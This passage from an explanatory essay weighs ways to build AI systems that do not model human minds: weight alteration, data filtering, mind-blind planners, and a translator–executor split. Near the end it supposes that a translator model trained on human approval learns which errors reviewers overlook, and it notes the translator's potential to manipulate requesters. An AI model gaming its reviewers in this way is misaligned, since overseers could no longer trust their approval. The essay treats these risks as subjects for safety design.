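| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.8% | 87.5% | 89.5% | 8.30 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, altered | 51.7% | 96.0% | 66.5% | 8.25 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.8% | 74.0% | 93.0% | 7.77 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini, altered | 63.4% | 73.0% | 90.0% | 7.67 |

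The version of Llama trained to follow instructions became better at the mistaken-Sam problems and much worse at the control. It apparently became more likely to say that Sam believed the label, whether or not Sam knew the label was wrong.

Most of the altered models also scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and became much worse at repeating a passage of text, especially a long one. Wu and colleagues trace this to the mechanism that most of these models use to encode the positions of words. Disturbing that mechanism makes it harder for a model to connect the right parts of a text, as it must to follow a story about a bag and its label. Jamba does not use this mechanism, and the team found no set of weights that significantly impaired the model when altered.

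Some of the drop in theory-of-mind scores may also be luck, because the team tried about 25 settings for each model and reported the one that lowered the score most. Even at that setting, the altered Llama solved about half of the problems. The study is therefore better evidence that these models are fragile than that their theory of mind can be removed without harming their other abilities.

### Keeping it out of the training data

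Developers might do better to prevent a model from learning about minds at all. Filtering training data has worked for at least one subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from the training text of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning it when trained further on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. But they could still use the information when the prompt contained it.

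Knowledge about weapons is concentrated in a fairly small number of technical documents, and a model can explain photosynthesis or write a poem without it. Evidence about human goals and beliefs, however, is spread across novels, emails, court judgments, product reviews, code comments and even recipes, which show what their authors expected readers not to know.

Suppose that 90% of a 10-trillion-word collection contains such evidence, and a filter catches 99% of it. The developer loses 89% of the collection, and the model still trains on 90 billion words that reveal something about minds, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. A stricter filter would leave little human language, and the resulting model might not understand even the literal meaning of "hand me the red key".

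A model that lacks facts about a pathogen cannot easily work them out, but every conversation gives a model new evidence about its user. If it has a general ability to find hidden causes, it could apply that ability to the user much as it would to a faulty engine. Filtering the training data might make a model worse at this, which could be of some use in limiting manipulation, but it is unlikely to produce a capable language model that has no estimate of its user's goals.

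### Systems that never learned about people

Other kinds of AI can comply with the ban because of how they are built. A classical planner receives a description of the current situation, a list of possible actions with their effects, and a goal. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It can route parcels, schedule machines in a factory or bring key 17 to a particular desk if somebody has described the relevant facts. It does not represent the person making the request unless its designers add that.

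A program that searches for proofs by applying logical rules can take any formal statement as its task, but not every system that proves theorems works this way. Claude, the AI behind the Riemann hypothesis proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, learned from human writing. The formal statement made its task unambiguous, but Claude still had knowledge of people.

Models trained only on physical measurements can predict tomorrow's weather from today's, or how air will flow around a wing. Combined with a search program, they can also design things. An engineer might ask for the lightest bracket that fits in a 20-centimetre cube and holds 500 kilograms, and the program would try shapes until it could find nothing lighter. It could search in the same way for a molecule that binds to a certain protein. But before it could search for "a drug that patients will be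 willing to take", someone would have to turn that into limits on side effects, the number of doses and perhaps the size of the pill.

These systems can therefore be very powerful, but they can only be given tasks whose success someone can define in terms of what the systems represent. Most people with a vague request would need help defining success this way.

### A translator and an executor

Like the temporal-logic translator, a language model could help by working out what the requester wants and writing a formal task for a separate mind-blind system, the executor, to carry out. How much safety this adds depends on which reason for the ban applies.

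The risk of manipulation mostly moves to the translator, which models the requester and talks to them. The executor has no such model to exploit. Developers could limit the damage by using a fairly weak language model as the translator, giving it no other tools and restricting it to fixed questions such as "Which of these three keys?" Each restriction also makes the translator less useful for turning vague wishes into tasks.

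The loss of independent checks shifts partly from the executor's plan to the translator's task. The executor's search for a bridge or transit plan was not shaped by what impresses reviewers, so their approval is still good evidence that the plan does what the formal task requires. Their approval of the task itself can be less reliable. Suppose the translator gets 90% of tasks right, and reviewers approve all of those but catch half of the wrong ones. An approved task is then right with probability 0.90/0.95, or about 95%. If training on approval has taught the translator which errors people overlook, reviewers might catch only a tenth of the wrong ones. The probability is then 0.90/0.99, or about 91%, barely higher than the 90% without review.

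The arrangement gives more protection against flipped signs. If a bug reverses "bring key 17 to the requester", the executor keeps the key away from them, which is annoying, but the harm is limited because the executor has no detailed account of human values to invert. That protection shrinks as tasks become richer. A transit specification containing thousands of residents' preferences would give a reversed optimiser thousands of preferences to act against.

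The risk of mind crime would be confined to the translator.

All this assumes that the translator does not pass its model of the user along with the task. A language that can only name one of 200 objects to fetch carries at most 7.6 bits per request, too few for a psychological profile. A richer format could easily carry more about the user, as OpenAI's record of an agreed scope shows. Its fields for cost and time would be safe enough, but it also has a free-text field for additional details. A translator could write there that the requester is anxious about being late and rarely checks the bill. An executor able to use that sentence would need to understand language and people, which would end the separation between the two systems.

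Without such a field, the executor has to stop whenever it meets something the task does not cover. If the corridor is blocked and the only other route leads through a meeting, it can report two options, waiting or interrupting the meeting. The translator must then ask the requester or guess their preference. This may happen only once on a short errand, but it could happen every day on a project lasting months, and the translator's guesses would gradually determine much of what the executor does.
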